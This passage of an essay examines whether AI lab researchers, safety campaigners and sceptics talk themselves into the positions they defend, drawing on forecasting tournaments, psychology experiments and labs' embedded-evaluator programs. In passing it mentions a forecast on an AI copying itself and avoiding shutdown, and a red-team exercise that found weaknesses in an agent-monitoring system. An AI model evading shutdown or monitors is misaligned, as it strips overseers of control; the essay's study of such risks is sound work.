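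The endorsements make a signature less informative. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that Mara privately wants these tools. If employees who want them would sign an unapproved letter 20% of the time, and those who don't would sign it 2% of the time, her signature should raise that to 91%. If her employer's support increases those figures to 30% and 10%, her signature should raise it only to 75%. (It isn't clear how many people signed before they knew what their employer thought.)

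Not signing is even weaker evidence of what someone thinks. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi quotes an early count in which 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed, based on LinkedIn's headcounts. So about 90% of Anthropic's employees hadn't signed a letter that their chief executive had, and they probably didn't all disagree with it. On the invented figures above, not signing should lower the outsider's estimate for Mara only from 50% to 44%.

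Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories were anonymous. Some may still have worried about their employer, while others may have feared online abuse or disliked publicity. Even anonymous signatures can encourage others to speak up, since they show how widely colleagues share a view. One signatory at Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once people at all the labs see that the others also want to slow down.

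The comments that 70 people added reveal more than the signatures. One named Google employee worried that the company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. A manager at Anthropic called the industry's whole project "insane and suicidal", given how little anyone knows about controlling it. Another Anthropic employee didn't think the pace was dangerous yet. At least some staff are evidently willing to go well beyond what their company says, so they can't be hiding much on this subject.

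But the letter is about the race as a whole. It blames competition, and someone who fully accepts the "race to the top" doctrine could sign it enthusiastically, because that doctrine also assumes that other labs would carry on if hers stopped. Hanna could sign it and still have talked herself into believing that three weeks of testing was enough. The letter does count against the stronger claim that working at a lab and defending it makes people stop worrying about AI in general. Some people who do both clearly still worry, including several executives who constantly defend their companies.

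### Do scripted lines persuade a speaker less?

A lab that wants to control what its staff say could give them approved lines. Hanna would then not have to come up with arguments herself, which should protect her somewhat from self-persuasion, although experiments comparing improvised speeches with read ones gave mixed results. It may also help if she regards the lines as the company's rather than her own, as with the paid participants in the audience-tuning research.

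That protection may not last through a real interview. The host will ask a question that the script doesn't cover, and Hanna will have to improvise reasons for a claim that she didn't choose and that is stronger than the one she would have made herself.

Reviewers can also cut parts of a draft rather than supply the wording. Suppose Hanna drafts a blog post with four reasons for the release and two doubts, and reviewers remove the doubts. She still came up with all the arguments herself, but the version she rereads and later quotes gives only one side. Researchers who have to convince several colleagues before they can publish, as DeepMind's reportedly did, also practice advocacy during the approval process.

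A researcher who drafts Senate testimony may end up more convinced by it than the chief executive who reads it out, though people watching the hearing probably wouldn't think to ask what she believes.

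## Do AI risk advocates and sceptics outside the labs persuade themselves too?

Some people who testify at such hearings have never worked at a lab. Suppose Ruth works for a charity that campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Owen writes a newsletter arguing that such campaigns exaggerate the danger. Both held their views before they started the work. Mara did too, and her view could still become more extreme, more certain or harder to change.

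A working paper called *Why They Disagree* sorts the arguments of AI "doomers" and "boomers" on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitions, factual claims, causal claims and moral premises. Sorting arguments this way can show where Ruth and Owen disagree, but not whether either of them came to hold a premise by defending it.

### A lab researcher, a campaigner and a sceptic

The table shows roughly how exposed each group is, but individuals vary. For example, some campaigners and sceptics are professors whose pay doesn't depend on what they say about AI.

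| | Lab researcher | Ruth, the campaigner | Owen, the sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | High, often with shares in the lab | Lower, from donors who share her worry | Lower, from subscribers who share his doubts |
| Choice of side | Chose the lab, which chose its position | Chose the cause | Chose the position |
| Audience | Podcast hosts, policymakers and colleagues | Supporters, journalists and policymakers | Mostly readers who agree with him |
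| Repetition | An occasional part of the job | Most of the job | Most of the job |
| Reputation | Suffers if the lab proves reckless | Suffers if the danger proves small | Suffers if the danger proves large |
| Contact with opponents | Outside critics, and perhaps doubters on the team | In debates, but rarely at work | In debates, but rarely among subscribers |

Ruth and Owen have far less money at stake than a researcher with several million dollars in shares. But either would lose most of their income by changing sides, and neither has a fortune to fall back on. Dissonance theory also suggests that low pay wouldn't protect them from persuading themselves. If Ruth privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% but tells a rally that AI will kill everyone, her modest salary does little to justify the exaggeration, so she should feel more pressure to believe it than if she were well paid.

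They also repeat themselves more than most lab staff. The Colorado students who kept stating a view later gave more extreme ratings, and a slogan or headline leaves even less room for doubt than those students had. So Ruth and Owen probably face less pressure from money than a lab researcher does, and more from repetition, though nobody seems to know which matters more.

### Four months of argument

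The closest evidence comes from people who forecast AI risk rather than campaign about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, spent four months estimating the chances of various disasters. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

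At the end of the forecasting tournament described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group had materially changed the other's views. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their view when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That pattern could also arise without such bias, since someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more capable should also expect most of the danger later.

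Those strong believers also overestimated how worried the other participants were about the long run. One participant wrote afterwards that he had spent so long on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress was mostly hype. He felt unprepared to argue with them.

Events haven't yet shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds the two groups about equally accurate overall.

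### Eight weeks with the other side

In *The Extinction Tournament*, posted on Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, the blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely come across the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other topics wasn't enough to absorb them. By then the institute had already run a second project devoted entirely to AI, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction below 1% in the tournament. They found 11 concerned people, mostly through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and expected each of them to put the chance above 10%.

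The two groups debated for eight weeks in April and May 2023, online and in one-to-one video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic participated for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Everyone estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
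| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 5, plus one who corrected a typing error | 4 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 0 | 6 |

Three of the six concerned people who became less worried attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, rather than to anything a sceptic had said. Percentages also make the sceptics' shift look smaller than it was. In odds, their median rose by a fifth, while the concerned group's fell by a quarter. But five sceptics moved up and four moved down, so the rise in their median may mean little.

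Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Disagreement about the next few years doesn't explain much of it either. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap for a typical pair.

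The sceptics and the concerned disagreed more about what happens later. Both groups thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at almost all economically important mental work (medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would develop goals that led them to kill everyone, thought doing so would be very hard, and expected society to respond better to the danger.

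Rosenberg and colleagues found an underlying difference in what the two groups counted as good evidence. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and took as its starting point the many species that died out after humans arrived.

### Which camp has more reason to fool itself?

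Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about this. A superforecaster who had taken part in the original tournament thought the group concerned about AI risk had more reason to be biased. The commenter argued that people in that group would be among the most important in history if they were right, and that stories about the end of the world give people a sense of meaning. A superforecaster who raises their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2%, in the commenter's view, loses very little.

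Another commenter objected that the institute had picked these sceptics because they confidently disagreed, so it was odd to treat them as neutral judges. The first commenter replied that the institute hadn't picked the superforecasters in the tournament that way, and they had hardly changed their views either.

The first commenter's argument is stronger for superforecasters than for someone like Owen. If Owen changed his mind, he would lose his subscribers and his reputation for seeing through hype, which is roughly what Ruth would lose if she changed hers. A motive is a reason to look for bias, but it doesn't show that Ruth or Owen has misjudged the danger.

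### Why the gap doesn't show self-persuasion

Self-persuasion could have kept the groups apart. Suppose a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% hears arguments that ought to double his odds, but writing replies to them halves his odds again. Another sceptic who starts at 1% finds the same arguments worthless, and writing replies has no effect on him. Both end at 1%, so their forecasts can't show which of them persuaded himself.

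The gap between the debaters also persisted through an hour of opposing argument, but a public draw had assigned their sides, so the assignment must have caused the gap. By contrast, the institute recruited the forecasters because they already disagreed, and they may have done so for years, with different reading, friends and ideas of good evidence. People also fail to agree on subjects other than AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that only about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent described any change in beliefs, while 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

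The results count slightly against a strong version of self-persuasion. If defending a view for eight weeks reliably made it more extreme, some of the concerned group should have become more worried, and none did. But they also had to summarise their opponents' case, which may have offset the effect. The news about regulation also gave them a reason to worry less.

Ordinary persuasion by peers may matter more. The forecasters considered how their own estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five named researchers on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) halved theirs. This was one of the most informative questions for the concerned group, one of whom would have dropped from 30% to 15%. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered wouldn't have changed their estimates. The institute thinks people probably treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new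 evidence, rather than following the group to fit in.

The institute could run a better test by recruiting both camps again and drawing lots to decide which case each person writes. It would tell everyone about the draw, then pay for accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within a year. If writing a case moved people towards it more than only reading it did, that would be self-persuasion.

### Changing one's mind in public

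FutureSearch, a company that studies forecasting, points out that most famous people in AI don't make specific predictions, and that those who do seldom update them. This makes it hard to tell whether they have changed their minds. A sceptic who called the danger "overblown" in 2022 can say so again in 2026 even if his private estimate has changed.

Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI employee, and the forecaster Eli Lifland have both warned of the dangers of advanced AI. During 2025, they moved their forecasts of when AI could do most mental work to a later date, then brought them forward in early 2026 because of rapid progress at Anthropic. The later date made their warnings less urgent, so the first change is some evidence that years of warning people hadn't fixed their views on timing. We can't tell from it whether warning people has affected how dangerous they think such AI will be when it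 arrives.

Publishing forecasts on a schedule may make such changes easier, because readers who expect a revision are less likely to see it as an embarrassing retreat. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures group says that its timelines have become slightly shorter and that it intends to keep revising them.

Someone can also become less worried because a campaign has worked. One concerned participant in the 2023 project lowered an estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because the public and leading figures had started to take the danger seriously. The better Ruth's campaign goes, the less worried she should be, but donors may give more to a charity that says the danger is growing.

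Superforecasters, the more sceptical group in the tournament, have recently raised their estimates of AI's importance. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from mid-2025 with answers from April and May 2026. Respondents rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the most important technology of a decade, 8 of a century and 9 of a millennium. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups in nine months.

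The experts and superforecasters also have similar timelines. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work) existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

People can come to agree that AI will be enormously important and still disagree about whether it will be a disaster, so none of this means that the superforecasters now share Ruth's view. The survey didn't ask these questions about extinction, and 70% of the superforecasters expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of the experts.

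### Is it safer to keep quiet?

Campaigning may harm judgement. A campaigner who warns about AI risk chooses arguments because they persuade people, and she can't easily tell her donors that the danger is smaller than she said last year. So perhaps a researcher who wants to judge the risk accurately should study it and leave the campaigning to others.

A campaigner could reply that the alternatives aren't neutral. If Ruth took a job at a lab, she would acquire shares in it and colleagues who favour its releases. The forensic experts' scores for offenders leaned towards the side they thought had hired them, even though they never had to argue for anything.

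Silence could bias her too. Suppose she worries about a release but says nothing, to stay on good terms with people at the lab. She may later decide that she can't have been very worried, or she would have spoken up. This is the reasoning self-perception theory describes, applied to something she didn't do. But it's speculative, and some evidence suggests that silence is safer. In the experiment by Higgins and Rholes, people who expected to describe a man to a listener but never did so showed no bias in memory.

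The reply therefore works better for employment than for silence. It also leaves open whether campaigning biases people more than working at a lab does. Other people can at least allow for Ruth's bias more easily, because they know which side she is on, whereas a lab employee who assesses risks but never speaks in public can look neutral.

### Do opposite biases cancel out?

If campaigners exaggerate the danger and sceptics play it down, the public might still hear something close to the truth on average. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of catastrophe. Ruth, a campaigner, has talked herself into doubling the odds and says 18%, while Owen, a sceptic, has talked himself into halving them and says 5%. A listener who takes the geometric mean of their odds gets 10%.

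This works only because the biases are equally strong and the listener hears both people equally often. If she hears three people like Owen for each one like Ruth, she ends up at about 7%. In practice, she doesn't know how biased anyone is, and she may not know how to average their estimates. For the final medians in the 2023 project, averaging the percentages gives about 10%, but taking the geometric mean of the odds gives only 1.7%.

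To cancel out, the biases also have to point in opposite directions on the question being asked. Ruth has a reason to overestimate how powerful AI will become, and Owen has a reason to underestimate it. A lab researcher's bias on this question resembles Ruth's, because powerful AI would make the researcher's shares valuable and Ruth's campaign urgent. But the researcher is more likely to share Owen's bias about whether the lab's latest release is safe. Including a third person's view can therefore make the average less accurate.

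Biases that cancel out can still prevent agreement. The two sides' guesses in the motorcycle case averaged out close to the judge's award, but the pairs who disagreed most were the least likely to settle. Ruth and a lab could similarly fail to reach a deal on outside safety testing that both would prefer to no deal, because each is too confident of getting its way without a compromise.

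## What can a research organisation do about it?

A short writing exercise can help people with opposing biases reach a deal. In their 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students learn which side they were on and then read the motorcycle case. About half the pairs then read that people in disputes often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, so the judge's ruling surprises them. These students listed the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating.

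Without the exercise, plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average $21,783 higher than defendants' guesses, and 65% of pairs settled. With it, the gap was $4,676 and 96% settled. The reduction in the gap has a margin of error of roughly $15,000, so the exercise may have removed much less of the bias than these averages suggest.

The list probably mattered more than the note, because earlier warnings about the bias had made no difference. Nobody on the other side saw the lists, so the students had no tactical reason to leave out their worst problems. Hanna might write a shorter list if her press office were going to read it.

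The exercise is a version of a technique that Lord, Lepper and Preston tested in *Considering the opposite* (1984). They looked at how people take in evidence about social issues and how they check their impressions of someone's personality. They encouraged people weighing studies of the death penalty to ask whether they would have rated the same study as highly if its results had favoured the other side. According to Babcock and colleagues, considering the opposite eliminated the bias. Telling people to be fair and unbiased helped less.

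Listing counterarguments also seems to work on experts. People's estimates tend to shift towards a number suggested to them beforehand. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested number influenced experts less if they first listed arguments against it.

Before her podcast, Hanna could ask whether she would have trusted a three-week test if it had found the model dangerous. Engel and Glöckner found that people gave less weight to the other side's evidence, and this question addresses that bias. She should probably list two or three weaknesses in the case rather than ten, because struggling to think of the last few might convince her that there are hardly any. None of these experiments tested people who had defended the same employer for years, so she may need to repeat the exercise.

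### Answering to someone whose views you don't know

A lab could require staff to justify their decisions, but this doesn't always reduce bias. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when it does, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. Accountability helps when people know before they decide that they will have to explain themselves, respect their audience but don't know its views, and have no earlier statement to justify.

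*Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment by Tetlock and two colleagues. People who knew their audience's opinion moved towards it. People who didn't know it, and hadn't committed themselves to a position, thought about the question in a more complex way. Those who had already committed themselves concentrated on defending what they had said.

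A podcast about a past release meets hardly any of Tetlock's conditions. Hanna's lab could do better by telling its safety assessors, before they start, that they will have to explain their conclusion to two outside specialists. It could pick the two at random from a pool of people with varied opinions and name them only on the day.

Answering to a product manager who wants to release the model could worsen the assessors' judgement. In *Do the Right Thing*, being accountable sometimes led advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement to emphasise what the people they answered to would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

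### A real dissenter or an appointed one

A lab could also appoint someone to argue against each release. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has tested whether appointed dissenters work as well as sincere ones. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) gives her account of one experiment, in which people discussed a compensation case with others whose arguments the researchers had written in advance. Each participant favoured a low payment and learned that at least two others agreed. In some groups, another member argued for a high payment, either as a sincere opinion or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, using the same arguments in both cases.

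The devil's advocate mostly led participants to think of more support for their original view, while the real dissenter made them think more widely. In 2001, Nemeth and colleagues varied what participants knew about the devil's advocate's own opinion, and compared the number and quality of their solutions. Participants did better with the real dissenter than with any version of the devil's advocate, including one who agreed with the position she had to argue. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

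Appointed dissenters may still be better than none. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, compared devil's advocates with a method in which people debate opposing plans. Across 25 groups, those with a devil's advocate planned from better assumptions but took longer. Every group used one of the two methods, so the experiment doesn't show whether either works better than ordinary discussion.

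If the debating results apply here, an appointed dissenter who prepares the case against a release could come to partly believe it. But her colleagues would still know that the lab had assigned her the role, and Nemeth's results suggest that this would weaken her influence.

It would be simpler to find people who already have doubts and invite them to the meeting. Hanna, at 40%, would have been a good choice. If the lab instead sends her on podcasts to defend its position, she may talk herself out of her doubts before the next release.

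### Changing who does what

In experiments, negotiators and people arguing about ballot propositions were less biased when they learned the facts before learning which side they were on. A lab's staff already know who employs them, but the lab could have several researchers assess a model before any of them knows who will defend its release. It could also withhold the planned release date from them.

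The legal scholar Christopher Robertson has proposed a stricter version for courts, in which an intermediary hires the expert without revealing which side is paying. The bias in the forensic experts' scores suggests that this would help. An AI lab could send outside raters transcripts from several companies' models with the names removed, though this wouldn't work for someone based in the lab's office.

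Labs could also keep their spokespeople away from safety decisions. That wouldn't stop spokespeople from persuading themselves, but it should reduce the harm. Labs would have to treat whoever drafts the talking points as a spokesperson too. But this separation might deprive safety staff of the benefit that Karnofsky saw in writing the report on Anthropic's safeguards.

Taking turns on podcasts is less obviously helpful. Suppose a first appearance shifts someone's view by 3 points and later ones do nothing. Splitting five podcasts among five researchers then shifts five people by 3 points instead of just one person. If every appearance adds 3 points, the team has five people who are off by 3 instead of one who is off by 15. Taking turns raises the team's average bias in the first case and leaves it unchanged in the second. It makes sense mainly when the frequent speaker also has a lot of influence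 over safety decisions. Otherwise, the lab would do better to give the podcasts to someone with no influence over those decisions.

### Recording private views

Before Hanna defends a release, she could take a few minutes to write down how likely she thinks it is that the decision was right and that particular problems will follow. Her view might still change, but she could check later whether it had without relying on memory. A private record might also help her resist pressure, as the erasable pad did for Deutsch and Gerard's students.

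But written doubts can create legal problems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California has sued OpenAI, accusing it of putting growth and fast development before safety. A company facing such a lawsuit may not want a record of a third of its researchers saying that a release was probably a mistake.

Anonymous surveys could show whether doubts are common, but an organisation would learn little from a badly designed one. Anthropic used a survey about staff's use of its models to support its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) thought the results provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of the sample size, the framing and how coarse the questions were. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to similar surveys.

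### Outsiders inside the lab

A lab can seek opinions from outside evaluators, who haven't spent years defending it. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees can see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may question them publicly. Other evaluators have less freedom, such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

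On 16 November, OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Many safety researchers thought the terms fell far short of Altman's promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One critic pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

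Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access isn't "employee-like". Its pilot lasts six weeks, and it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings. Apollo has a team of six for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes Apollo as saying that it can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms that information or Apollo can establish it independently.

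Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list, though it can ask to talk to more people. Limits like this make it harder to discover whether staff privately doubt what their company says, because an evaluator would be most likely to hear those doubts in a conversation the employer hadn't arranged.

Fear could also keep staff quiet. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed their account and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. By contrast, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working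 on the same risks.

Some evidence suggests that outsiders notice things insiders miss and are willing to disagree. In its review of the February risk report, METR found that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's agent-monitoring system and discovered several new vulnerabilities.

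But evaluators can come to favour a lab too. They work among its staff, whose opinions they may respect, and they may hope to be invited back. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work of another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI is covering the computing costs.

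Bias matters more when the evidence is unclear, as it often is in AI safety. Researchers told NPR that tests often can't predict how a model will behave in the real world (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026), so two careful evaluators could read the same results and disagree.

### What labs have adopted, and at what cost

The table lists the measures with the most direct evidence first. It includes only what labs have made public, and the costs are mostly rough judgements.

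| Measure | Evidence that it improves judgement | Known use at AI labs | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Listing weaknesses or considering the opposite | Several experiments, including one on negotiators | Anthropic's report on its safeguards came close | Perhaps an hour per person |
| Learning the facts before one's side | Experiments on negotiators and ballot propositions | None known | Assessors can't know the release plan |
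| Accountability to an unknown audience | Many experiments, but it helps only under narrow conditions | None known | Slower decisions and specialists' time |
| Inviting real dissenters | Experiments on the range and quality of ideas | OpenAI's channel for concerns protects dissenters but doesn't bring them into meetings | Longer meetings |
| Blind assessment | Indirect, from the bias of experts who thought they knew who had hired them | None known | Raters lose useful context |
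| Embedded evaluators | Examples of useful criticism, but no experiments | Anthropic and, with less access, OpenAI | Staff time, computing and the risk of leaks |
| Private forecasts and anonymous surveys | They reveal bias more than they reduce it | Anthropic's survey covered model use, not doubts about releases | A few minutes per person, and legal risk |
| Separating or rotating spokespeople | No direct tests | None known | Less informed speakers, or more people affected |

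The measures at the top are also among the cheapest, so a lab needn't wait for better evidence before trying them.

### A test that a lab could run

A lab could measure how much defending a decision changes its own researchers' minds. An outside university could recruit volunteers from the lab and pick two past releases that they know roughly equally well. Each volunteer would privately forecast several checkable outcomes for both releases, such as whether outside researchers will report another serious fault within six months. A public draw would then decide which release each person defends.

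Hanna draws A, prepares a case for it and defends it in a half-hour mock podcast. She spends the same amount of time listing arguments for and against B, so that thinking longer about A can't explain any difference. She repeats her forecasts the next day and again a month later, with a prize for accuracy like the one the debaters were offered. Half the volunteers defend B instead, which cancels out differences between the releases.

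If the volunteers' forecasts become more favourable to the release they defended than to the other, defending it probably caused the difference. Once the outcomes are known, the university can also check whether defending a release made forecasts less accurate.

The test could instead compare one group of people who defend a release with another group who don't. To detect an effect of size *d*, each group would need about

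2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

people. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For a *d* of 0.25, that comes to about 250 people per group, or 500 altogether, which is more than many labs could recruit.

Comparing each person's two releases needs far fewer people, because someone who is generally optimistic will tend to be optimistic about both, and the comparison removes that difference. If a person's scores for the two releases have a correlation of *r*, the total number needed is about

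2 × (1 − *r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

With a correlation of 0.7, the study needs about 75 people. If each spends four hours on it, that takes 300 hours of staff time, or roughly two months of one person's work.

Both assumptions could be too optimistic. If the correlation is only 0.5, the test needs about 125 people. The tuition experiment found an effect close to 0.25, but if defending a release has only half that effect, the test needs about 300 people even with a correlation of 0.7. Several labs could pool their volunteers, and adjusting for the first forecasts should reduce the number needed.

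The experiment might bias people who make safety decisions. The university should get an independent ethics committee to review it, avoid releases that are still under discussion, and exclude anyone responsible for related decisions. It should tell volunteers beforehand that defending a release may change their minds, even if the warning weakens the effect a little. The mock podcasts should stay private, and managers shouldn't learn who refused or withdrew. The university should still try to collect forecasts from volunteers who drop out after the draw, since they may most dislike the release they drew.

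To keep their answers private, volunteers could link their forecasts with a code they make up instead of their names. They should answer on the university's website using their own devices. With only 75 people, a job title and a start date could identify someone, so the university shouldn't ask for either. The lab should receive only averages, and a contract should bar it from requesting individual answers. The university should delete the individual answers once it has checked the results, and warn volunteers that a court might demand them before then.

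The university should also publish its study plan beforehand and have the right to publish the results whatever they are. Otherwise, the lab might delay publication if the study found that its spokespeople were persuading themselves of the positions they defended.
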